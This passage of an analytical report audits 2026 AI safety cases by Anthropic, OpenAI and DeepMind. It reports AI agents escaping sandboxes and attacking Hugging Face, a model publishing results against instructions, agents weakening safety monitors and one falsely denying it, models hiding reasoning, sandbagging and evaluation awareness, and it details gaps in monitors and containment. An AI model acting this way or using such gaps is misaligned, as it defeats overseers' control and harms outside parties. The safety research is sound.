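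The company's records have also proved incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during misconfigured evaluations. One took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not find it until August, so it made the case in its February sabotage report on that model without knowing about the incident. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so the incident is weak evidence of a wish to do harm. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, all with minimal effects so far.

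Outside review has been mixed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the February Risk Report adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

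Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request one but had not done so for the August report, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the misalignment section anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

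### The audit

The levels are again minimums. They apply to the links in the 2024 sketches, for which the Risk Reports supply some of the evidence.

| Link | Strongest evidence above | Level in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm features exist | DeepMind's practical tests of sparse autoencoders | 3, mainly unfavourable |
| Features keep their meaning | A proposal to repeat the validation on altered models | 2 |
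| The autoencoder misses nothing important | A proposed calculation from backdoor experiments | 2 |
| Steering convinces the model | Anthropic's adjustment of a Claude model's activations to study evaluation awareness | 3, promising |
| The whole procedure catches misaligned models | The hidden-objective experiment by Marks and colleagues | 4, mixed |
| The model is not deceptive before preference training | None; the sketch assumes it | 1 |
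| Training does not reward deception | Anthropic's analysis of the training behind Mythos 5 | 4, moderately favourable by its own account |
| The scratchpad is effective and faithful | DeepMind's tests of whether models can evade monitors | 3, favourable on hard tasks |
| Deception in use would show up in training | None; the sketch assumes it | 1 |
| The model does not hack exploration | The untested ideas in the debate sketch | 2 |
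| Monitoring and limits contain an untrusted model | Control evaluations and monitoring inside companies | 4, mixed |
| The company never trains against its own alarms | Internal rules and reviews | Not scored: largely a non-research dependency |

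## OpenAI's safety cases for frontier training

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in September 2026, after its models had got past several of its safeguards. An auditor can therefore compare this plan with what happened when some of the steps it depends on failed. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its 2024 sketches for a model that did not exist yet.

OpenAI's earlier plan focused on release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before deployment for any model that reached High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Only models at the next level, Critical, also needed safeguards during development. OpenAI treated long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research topics that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents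 hacked startup*, the company announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026 and acknowledged that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

### What failed in 2026

The first failure involved a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let some employees use it under monitoring, and it took actions that nobody had authorised. In one case it published a result outside the company after being told to share it only internally. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's evaluations had not captured these failures, so the claim that failed was that tests before deployment predict behaviour in use. The controls also checked only one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable actions that added up to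 something no one would have approved. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added a monitor that follows the whole series, and then restored limited access.

In July 2026, agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for these tests. Staff were also slow to respond, because they investigated an outage the agents had caused without grasping the scale of the problem.

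On 20 September a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been cut off. This time the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run should have stopped automatically and did not, there was confusion about whether to stop it, and somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If that rule covered this alert, as it seems to have, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most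 capable models for 11 days.

### The guidelines of 28 September

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* during that halt. The paper recommends that developers prepare structured safety documentation before a frontier model goes through reinforcement learning. Agents run code and use tools during this stage, so they can do damage long before anyone decides whether to release them. The July and September incidents both happened inside the company's research systems, so a safety case written for the release decision would have come too late. Feakins and colleagues make a similar objection, that AI safety cases neglect everything before deployment. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but leave out internal and external deployment.

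The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and an outline by thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, give the main technical safeguards:

- Alignment: people and AI agents check the training data so that a run does not reward cheating, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers measure alignment, include worst-case stress tests, and set thresholds for evaluation awareness that block a run. Automated graders never see the model's reasoning.
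- Containment: developers use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack their own sandboxes, along with every service the model could touch, and close the gaps they find.
- Monitoring: a live system tuned to miss as little as possible alerts a person on call and can pause a run before it does harm.

OpenAI also wants developers to store transcripts of what agents did in a form that nobody can edit afterwards.

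IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes operational guidelines under which several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review a run and can each veto it. The managers responsible for the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace what a misaligned model was used for, because it may have generated training data or graded other models before anyone noticed the fault. Other guidelines recommend written dissents before a run, and investigations and public disclosure after an incident.

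OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Yet by November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The approved documents probably fall well short of the ideal OpenAI described in September.

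thezvi thought the guidelines would put OpenAI miles ahead of existing practice, though they would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He most wanted a rule that an attempt counts as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. The omission matters for coverage. Blocked attempts are much more common than disasters, and they are some of the most direct evidence about whether alignment training worked.

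### Why training leans on containment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the plan to deployment. It arranges the company's protections in four layers, so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or give warning. It also divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, other people and organisations get access. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

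During training, OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring because, in its words, "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". In frontier training, sandboxes limit what the model may do, virtual machines separate it from the underlying computer, and a further barrier now cuts the whole cluster off from the live internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of this containment.

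Containment had failed twice in three months, but relying on it has one large advantage over relying on alignment. Engineers can attack a barrier today, see whether it holds and repair it. Several barriers are better than one, but they are open to common-cause failure, because a model that becomes much better at finding security flaws threatens them all.

The plan is weaker at the next stage, internal deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees may then give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. Alignment is the safeguard that OpenAI trusted least during training, and much of the evidence for it has to come from the research stage, when the model had no live internet access. OpenAI therefore needs a reason to think that good behaviour will carry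 over once the model can do much more.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its most capable public model, after internal tests showed that it was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what they had authorised. The model did not conceal these faults. Tests are less reliable at finding faults that a model does conceal, and this problem is growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, says that OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

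### How good is the new monitoring?

OpenAI's monitoring is a series of filters, like the one in Google DeepMind's plan. Small classifiers read the monitored model's internal activations. A reviewer model then examines that model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents go through the full record and decide whether to involve a person. In August OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored models.

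OpenAI is still finding out whether the classifiers recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. As a precaution, it also passes on a random 5 percent of the traffic they do not flag, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. If the classifiers miss a kind of misbehaviour entirely and the sample picks whole episodes at random, the chance of including at least one episode of it is 5 percent if there is one, 40 percent if there are ten and 90 percent if there are 45. The sample is therefore a poor defence against an agent that misbehaves only once.

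OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded July activity with the new monitors running. This was a sensible check, since a monitor that missed this incident would have been useless. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to intervene.

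The replay cannot show how often the monitors would catch a new incident. Even if July's incident were a random draw from all possible incidents, one success would rule out only detection rates below 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It would take 59 successes in a row to support a rate of 95 percent. The incident was not a random draw, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring in response to it. The company has not published detection rates, and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

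A recording also can't show how an agent would react to the monitors. The July agents acted without them, and an agent that knew about them might hide its reasoning or choose a different route. OpenAI's test on the long-running model addressed this by putting the model back into reconstructions of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But a model that can react may also behave well the second time. OpenAI acknowledged that the model did not always attempt the same misaligned action, partly because the reconstructions were imperfect.

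The September incident is stronger evidence of detection because it was live and new. It is also limited evidence, because OpenAI learned of the incident from the monitor and might never have learned of one that the monitor missed. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested an earlier version of the monitoring and found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed.

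An alert also has to lead to action. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that must authorise every request a research job makes to a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that it cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and refuses every request if it fails. In September, though, most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. Control Room could shorten that delay too, because a monitor can send the order without waiting for a person. This requires a monitor that rarely raises false alarms, and in late October false alarms were still so common that only alerts from frontier training could call out a responder at any hour. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

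The agents may also interfere with the monitors. In early October, after the guidelines appeared, two agents weakened parts of the internal monitoring during routine coding tasks. One suppressed security alerts, and the other removed a safety monitor and later wrongly denied it. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and then read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and was testing whether its models look for reasons to avoid oversight.

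OpenAI defends this cycle of failure and repair by arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. It found that a model that improved on tests derived from real incidents also behaved more safely in use. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi objects that a company that patches one problem after another is sitting on a time bomb. Both could be right for a while. The patches may prevent visible failures while the remaining ones become harder to notice, even as the company's measurements show steady improvement.

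### What engineers can do now and what needs research

Following most of the guidelines on containment and operations takes engineers, money and management attention. OpenAI needs no new science to isolate its clusters, keep records that nobody can alter, give senior staff a veto and trace the uses of a faulty model. But Help Net Security reports that the stricter requirements caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

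The parts of the plan that depend on research are harder to schedule. Developers need to know what a good test result means if the model recognised the test, and how much evaluation awareness should be enough to block a training run. They also need monitors that catch kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before. The plan depends most on monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

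Keeping a model's reasoning away from the graders is easy to put into practice, but it makes some cheating harder to penalise. The rule follows from the OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues mentioned earlier. When training penalised suspicious reasoning, the model kept cheating but stopped writing its intentions down, as The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reported. OpenAI therefore does not change the reward when a monitor flags something in training. Cheating that only the monitor detects still earns its reward, and training strengthens it. The guidelines call for better graders to catch such cases, but those graders can't use the reasoning, which is the best evidence that a model is cheating.

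Protecting the reasoning from graders has also not been enough to keep it monitorable. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports results from more than 13,000 tasks testing whether a model could alter its written reasoning on instruction. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 percent. When OpenAI told Astra that the company was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning. Its monitorability fell further when researchers told it to evade the monitor. OpenAI called the overall decline from earlier models substantial, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, said his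 investigation of the July incident would have been much harder without the written reasoning.

However, Astra could not consistently disguise its methods on more complicated problems, though it was improving, according to Bensinger (2026) in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. This fits DeepMind's argument that a model needs its written reasoning to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's researchers add that a model's ability to alter its reasoning does not prove that it intends to deceive, and that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

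Astra also produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The lower count could mean that Astra misbehaves less or, if the flags depend on what a monitor can read, that it misbehaves just as often but is half as likely to be caught. To tell which is true, OpenAI would need a measure of misbehaviour that does not depend on the model's reasoning.

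According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's research on models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra attributes the decline in monitorability partly to greater capability and partly to companies' choices about architecture, training and computing costs. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. Developers may therefore be able to recover some monitorability by using more computing power, though the extra amount needed grows with the number of users. They could also rely more on a model's internal activations, but the plan has less evidence to draw on there.

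thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. He sees no plan to reverse the trend, although he thinks that monitors which read both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed making monitorability the main criterion for crossing a first industry-wide capability limit, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

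Outside researchers have begun to examine the question. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that it will assess:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
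2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

These are closer to the links of a safety case than the guidelines are, and the first resembles Anthropic's incentives sketch. The third depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of observed attempts is weak evidence if nobody could have observed them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi objects that the assessors still lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

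### The audit

The levels are minimums, as before.

| Link | What the plan needs | Strongest evidence above | Level in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | Graders that catch cheats without seeing the reasoning | Baker and colleagues' experiments; OpenAI's reviews of its own training data | 4, mixed |
| Alignment tests predict behaviour in use | Results that hold when a model recognises a test or gains more access | Tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra but missed the long-running model's failures | 4, mixed |
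| Reasoning stays monitorable | Text that reveals misbehaviour, even if the model knows about the monitor | Tests of GPT-5.5 Thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 4, unfavourable and getting worse |
| Monitors catch familiar misbehaviour | High detection rates with few false alarms | The July replay and the September detection | 4, favourable in two cases; rates unpublished |
| Monitors catch unfamiliar misbehaviour | Detection of failures that nobody has used to design the monitor | Activation classifiers, still under evaluation, and a 5 percent random sample | 2 |
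| Agents leave the monitors alone | Models that preserve safeguards during ordinary work | Two agents weakened the monitoring in October | 4, unfavourable |
| Containment holds | Several barriers that a skilled model cannot cross | Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models; two escapes before the latest changes | Not scored: largely a non-research dependency |
| The company stops a run in time | A quick decision and a reliable way to enforce it | Control Room's 35-second limit; a delay of two and a half hours in September | Not scored: largely a non-research dependency |
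| Senior staff use their vetoes | Managers who will accept delay and cost | Halts in August and September, and the cancelled release | Not scored: a non-research dependency |

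## Safety case templates that rest on capability evaluations

OpenAI needs sandboxes, monitors and vetoes because its models can do serious damage. A developer with a weaker model can still make the inability argument, which is that tests show the model could not do serious harm even if nobody tried to stop it. Google DeepMind still accepts risk on this basis in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels is acceptable to develop and deploy, because it should lack the abilities that the dangerous scenarios require.

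The argument is attractive because nobody has to find out what the model wants. But it gets weaker with every more capable model.

### The cyber template, claim by claim

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to hacking. The template's top-level claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They did not quantify "unacceptable", because nobody could estimate such risks reliably and a number would make the case look more rigorous than it was.

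The template first splits the claim into conventional and novel attacks. Developers can test a model on conventional attacks but not on attacks that nobody has thought of. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could come too fast for these measures and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim without arguing why it is enough. This half of the case is also a control argument, because monitoring and withdrawal are safeguards and do not show that the model is incapable of a novel attack.

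For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each naming an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person without security expertise uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests the easiest risk models first, reasoning that an AI that cannot help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

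Some evidence from another field goes against this theory. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that in chemistry and biology the model could save time for technically trained people but was of little use to others and sometimes hindered them. If hacking is similar, tests with novices would miss the help a model gives experts.

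The next claim is that certain test tasks can stand in for real attacks. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how novices and apprentices score with only a search engine. The volunteers who provide these scores may not try as hard as criminals would. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to pick tasks that the model fails.

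The last claims concern how the developer runs the tests. A low score might only mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do, so they should improve the prompts, give the model tools, and fine-tune it on similar tasks until the gains become small. Even then, a government might have a private collection of software flaws and train the model better than the testers could. Goemans and colleagues suggest cautious thresholds to allow for this.

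The model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, and considered it less relevant to a safety case that covers only misuse.

### How the cyber evidence ran out

Google DeepMind's tests follow the same reasoning and have produced real results. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and estimated what each phase had cost the attackers. It then commissioned 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, to test the skills involved. A model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and is counted as solving it if any attempt succeeds.

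The Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hard challenges, and in November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. That put it over the alert threshold, which Google DeepMind sets below the critical level. The company had expected the challenges to become too easy and had ordered 13 harder ones, each a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, and the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level.

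The inability claim therefore still held, but it rested on different evidence. If the challenges were a random sample of complete attacks, thirteen failures would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a model that can solve a fifth of such attacks. The harder challenges also require the model to finish the attack alone, whereas a criminal could do the stages that the model cannot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the next model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and was again above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

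The argument stopped holding for OpenAI's most capable agents in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. More tests can't restore it, because failing a test only makes it more likely that a model lacks a capability, and a real attack shows that the model has it. The template also covered only AI that helps human attackers, so a developer could have supported every claim in it and still missed an attack that agents carried out on their own. Goemans and colleagues left such attacks for later research because they still seemed speculative in 2024.

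### The same argument applied to scheming

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, divide the risk from scheming into three probabilities:

P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes a catastrophe, if it schemes)

If any of the three factors is close to zero, so is their product. A developer can use an inability argument to address the first factor, by arguing that the model cannot scheme, or the third, by arguing that it can scheme but lacks the skills to do serious harm.

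To test the first ability, the developer gives the model a goal and a strong reason to hide it. A model capable of scheming will realise that its overseers are an obstacle to the goal, and will play along for a while, try to evade or disempower them, or try to change their goals. Balesni and colleagues distinguish three levels of this ability, in which the reasoning is visible in the model's output, disguised in the output, or hidden entirely in its internal activations. A monitor can still catch a model that can scheme only with visible reasoning.

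Sandbagging matters much more here than in the cyber template, because a schemer has an obvious motive to look harmless. Balesni and colleagues give three ways to argue that a model is not doing it:

- The model is incapable of sandbagging. This becomes circular if the test is for the very abilities that sandbagging requires.
- A monitor would notice the intention. This works only while the model's reasoning is visible.
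- The developer has prevented it, for example by training the model on half of the test tasks and scoring it on the other half. A model that does well on the first half would find it hard to feign inability on the second.

The third way requires training examples that come from someone at least as skilled as the model really is and that suit the way the model solves problems. Expert demonstrations may meet both conditions for a model that is a mediocre hacker, but nobody can supply the examples for a model that is better than the experts.

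Balesni and colleagues also work through a hypothetical case in which inability arguments fail. An agent prepares training data for other models inside an AI company, and the threat is that it will corrupt the data so that a customer's payments are misdirected. The agent does well on most tests of visible scheming, so the developers cannot argue that it is incapable of scheming. When they tell it to carry out the attack in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time, so they cannot argue that it is incapable of causing the harm. They then have to rely on control, and a red team defeats two monitoring systems before the developers find one that is good enough.

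In the final version, the automated monitor misses 1 percent of attacks and human reviewers wrongly clear 0.5 percent of the rest, so about 1.5 percent get through. Half of those fail because of the agent's own mistakes, so the risk is roughly 0.75 percent. This figure covers the whole deployment only if the company shuts the agent down the first time it is caught, and OpenAI's slow response in September is a reason to doubt that the company would.

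### DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They claimed that a misaligned AI needs two abilities to cause severe harm through sabotage. One is stealth as good as that of the most skilled people. The other is basic situational awareness, which means working out and using the relevant facts about its own deployment. They argued from test results that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

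In one stealth test, the agent works in customer support under rules that slow it down. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the agent scores best by working out how the checks operate and breaking the rules without getting caught. In one awareness test, the task requires the agent to write more than its settings allow. It can pass only by noticing the limit and changing its settings.

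Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for awareness and stealth, with 50 attempts at each test. The model solved three of the 11 awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests that have reported results. The report gives the number of stealth tests as five in one part and four in another. Google DeepMind did not set explicit criteria for accepting risk based on these scores, because it considers the method too new.

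In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on other awareness tests were inconsistent, and it stayed below the alert threshold. Its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. The safety argument requires a model to lack only one of the two abilities, awareness or stealth, so the argument originally had some redundancy. If awareness continues to improve, the argument will depend entirely on a handful of stealth tests.

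Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the original case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment. The reviewers also found no proof that the model was not sandbagging.

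The reviewers' most interesting objection is to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They cite a faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a coding error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. In both cases, ordinary controls let a harmful change through without any stealth. CrowdStrike's loss meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, though Knight Capital's falls short. Google DeepMind could reply that it meant something worse, incidents that significantly harm humanity, but the reviewers also complain that it had not said how much harm counts as significant.

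The case also had no end date. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so the company is building one of the abilities its argument relies on the model lacking. They want the case to state what behaviour would invalidate it. The illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues does something similar by including margins for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for a set amount of further training.

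### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness undermines tests of what a model chooses to do more easily than capability tests, which measure what it can do. If a model recognises a test of its choices, that alone can make the result misleading. A model that recognises a capability test may still do its best, and its score is misleading only if it also has a reason to sandbag.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes measurements of the second kind. The researchers used Gram, an automated auditor that turns short descriptions into simulated tasks lasting many turns. Gemini models misbehaved in 2 to 3 percent of scenarios, and in up to 8 percent when the auditor acted as a red team. Gemini 3 models showed noticeably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models. Models also correctly recognised some scenarios as tests. They then usually acted more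 safely, though recognition sometimes led them to misbehave.

This makes the rates hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of scenarios, but recognises half of all the scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its rate in the other half is then 4 percent. If it recognises 90 percent as tests, its rate in the rest is 20 percent. The measured rate can also be too high, because a model that takes none of the scenarios to be real may do things it would otherwise avoid, as may have happened in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations.

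A developer therefore has to measure whether the model recognises the test as well as how it behaves. Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about testing is the obvious method, but it misses a model that notices the test and writes nothing about it. Signs of evaluation awareness have also increased between OpenAI's recent models, so the same good result is weaker evidence when it comes from the newer model.

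Even a model that cannot recognise tests could pass them while scheming. Balesni and colleagues describe a strategy in which a model misbehaves in only one of every 10,000 opportunities. A set of 1,000 tempting scenarios would have about a 10 percent chance of catching it. The model would misbehave about 100 times in a million real opportunities.

### What replaces inability

Once a developer can no longer argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, it needs an argument from control or trustworthiness. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company must use a safety case to help assess its mitigations when a model reaches a critical capability level. But stealth and situational awareness now have only a "tracked" level, a new category for risks that arise at lower capability. A model that reaches this level needs an assessment but no safety case. The company can accept the risk if the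 mitigations are good enough or if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations.

The assessment is necessary before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development, so it could come too late for incidents like OpenAI's in July and September.

Evidence about a model's inclinations is a weak substitute for evidence that it is incapable of causing severe harm. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that alignment arguments could support a safety case but would not be enough on their own. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind still judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. A later model with the same tendency and better skills would need a different safety argument.

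Control is further along, and developers can test it on today's models. But a control test is convincing only if the red team is better at getting around the safeguards than the model is. Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to show this, and were unsure whether a red team could outperform a sufficiently capable model. Control arguments may therefore also stop holding as models become more capable, though later than inability arguments.

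Safeguards against human misuse are easier to keep under review. Clymer and colleagues (2025) wrote an example safety case for such safeguards, with links in the argument that a developer can keep measuring after release. If skilled testers need 100 hours to get past a model's safeguards at launch but only ten hours six months later, the developer learns that a link has weakened and can repair it, perhaps before anyone has done much damage. Such a case needs a routine for revision, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for updating a case when a system changes or goes back into service.

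The accuracy of the measurement depends on the testers' skill. Anthropic's automated red-teaming beat human attackers almost every time, so a developer that had relied on the human results would have overestimated its protection. The automated system was also much faster, which makes frequent measurement practical. There is no equivalent test for scheming, because although a company can hire people to imitate criminals, it cannot be sure that anyone is imitating its own model well.

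### The audit

The levels are minimums. Where several companies have tested a link, the result may differ between their models.

| Link | What the template needs | Strongest evidence above | Level in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk models cover the attacks that matter | A list that leaves out no easier or more damaging route | DeepMind's study of past attacks; no test of completeness | 2 |
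| Novel attacks come to light in time | Monitoring and withdrawal that are faster than the harm | A proposed procedure | 2 |
| Test tasks stand in for real attacks | Scores that predict success outside the test | Gemini 3 Pro's 11 of 12 on single skills and 0 of 13 on complete attacks | 4, mixed |
| The model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack | Failure even with strong tools and prompts | DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro; the attack by OpenAI's agents | 4, favourable for Gemini, refuted for OpenAI's agents |
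| The model does not sandbag | A method that brings out abilities it wants to hide | Proposals to train on half of the test tasks | 2 |
| Severe harm requires stealth and awareness | Grounds for excluding simpler routes | DeepMind's threat modelling, which Barrett and colleagues dispute | 1 |
| The model lacks stealth or awareness | Failure that carries over to deployment | DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 4, favourable but weakening |
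| Recognising a test does not change behaviour | Results that hold when the model believes the situation is real | Gram's simulated scenarios | 4, unfavourable |
| Misuse safeguards hold as attackers improve | Repeated measurement by capable attackers | Anthropic's automated red-teaming | 4, favourable for the measurement, not necessarily for the safeguards |

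## What the plans need besides research: security, time and institutions

Several links in the audits above have no score because they depend on something other than new knowledge. Even if every research link in the debate safety case reached level 5 with favourable results, its other links could still fail. A foreign intelligence service could copy the agent and run it outside the sealed datacentre. If a rival was about to overtake it, the company could skip the retraining that keeps the agent honest. An engineer could report a breach of a deployment rule to managers who were free to ignore the report.

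Developers have already failed at things they knew how to do. OpenAI had misalignment monitors in July 2026 but had not switched them on for the tests in which its agents broke out. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, the head of the French think tank CeSIA writes that Anthropic repeatedly trained against its models' written reasoning by accident, the kind of mistake the company had warned about in its 2024 sketches. The writer, who acknowledges an interest because CeSIA does advocacy, also cites ratings by SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management. Anthropic had the highest score, 35 percent, but a company could score 59 percent by adopting every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry.

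### Plans A to D

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, described four situations that differ in how hard the people in charge are trying to prevent an AI takeover. He called them Plans A, B, C and D.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time to spend on safety | What drops out compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under an agreement with real enforcement | About a decade | |
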